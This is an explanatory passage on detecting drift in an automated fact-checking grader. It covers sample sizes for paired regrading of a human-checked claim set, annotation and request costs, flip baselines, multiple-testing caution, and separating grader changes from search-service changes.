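A team can check whether a grader has drifted by keeping a set of claims that people have checked and regrading it every month and after every known update. Comparing the old and new verdicts on each claim is much more sensitive than comparing scores on two different samples, because most claims get the same verdict both times and only the changed verdicts affect the comparison.

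Suppose an update flips 5% of the verdicts. It moves 3.5% of the claims from "not supported" to "supported" and 1.5% the other way, for a net shift of two percentage points. With d for the share of verdicts that flip and s for the net shift, the number of claims needed is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − s²) ÷ s²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a shift of this size. Here n = 7.84 × 0.0496 ÷ 0.0004, or about 970 claims. A set that large should have about 34 flips in one direction and 15 in the other. If flips in both directions were equally likely, a difference of 19 among 49 flips would be 2.7 standard deviations from zero. If the team drew a new sample of claims on each date, it would need about 6,500 claims each time to detect a fall from 22% to 20% in the share marked unsupported.

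The required number rises quickly for smaller shifts and for graders that change their verdicts more often:

| Verdicts that flip | Net shift, in percentage points | Claims needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 430 |
| 5% | 2 | 970 |
| 10% | 2 | 1,950 |
| 5% | 1 | 3,900 |

Most of the work is in the human labels. FACTORY's annotators needed 12 minutes per sentence, and at that rate checking 970 claims takes 194 hours, but this only has to be done once. Regrading the claims in batches of ten takes 97 requests, which cost about $3.40 at the price that Prasad and colleagues quote.

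Some verdicts will flip even without an update, so the team should first grade the set twice on the same day and count the flips. If a later test shows many more, that suggests the grader has changed, even if the net shift is zero. For example, the new grader might accept more claims about local founders and reject an equal number of additional claims about film dates. Counting flips by subject would reveal this, although the counts are only rough for subjects with few claims.

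The team can use the human labels to tell whether a change is an improvement. If the 34 claims that the grader now accepts are true, its false alarm rate has fallen, but if they are false, it is missing more false claims. To detect a two-point change in the false alarm rate alone, the team needs about 970 true claims, which means a set of roughly 1,200 if 80% of its claims are true. The true claims should include some that people have confirmed from an archive, like the one about Ada Finch.

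Claims in the set should include dates where possible, and someone has to recheck those whose truth can still change. Taking only one claim from each answer, as Amatya and colleagues did in their human audit, prevents a single badly graded answer from causing many flips. The set should stay private so that the grader can't find the labels online. If a team tests every month at the 5% level and the tests are independent, it has about a 46% chance of at least one false warning in a year, so it should repeat a positive test before acting on it.

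To find the cause of a confirmed shift, the team can grade the set once from the saved pages and once with live search. If the verdicts shift both times, the grader has changed. If they shift only with live search, the likely causes are the search service, the web or how the new grader searches.

The team can then regrade its older models' saved answers with the new grader, which puts the old and new models on the same scale. For 500 answers with 40 claims each, this takes 2,000 batched requests and costs about $70. If the team no longer has the old answers, it should start a new series of scores instead of extending the old one.
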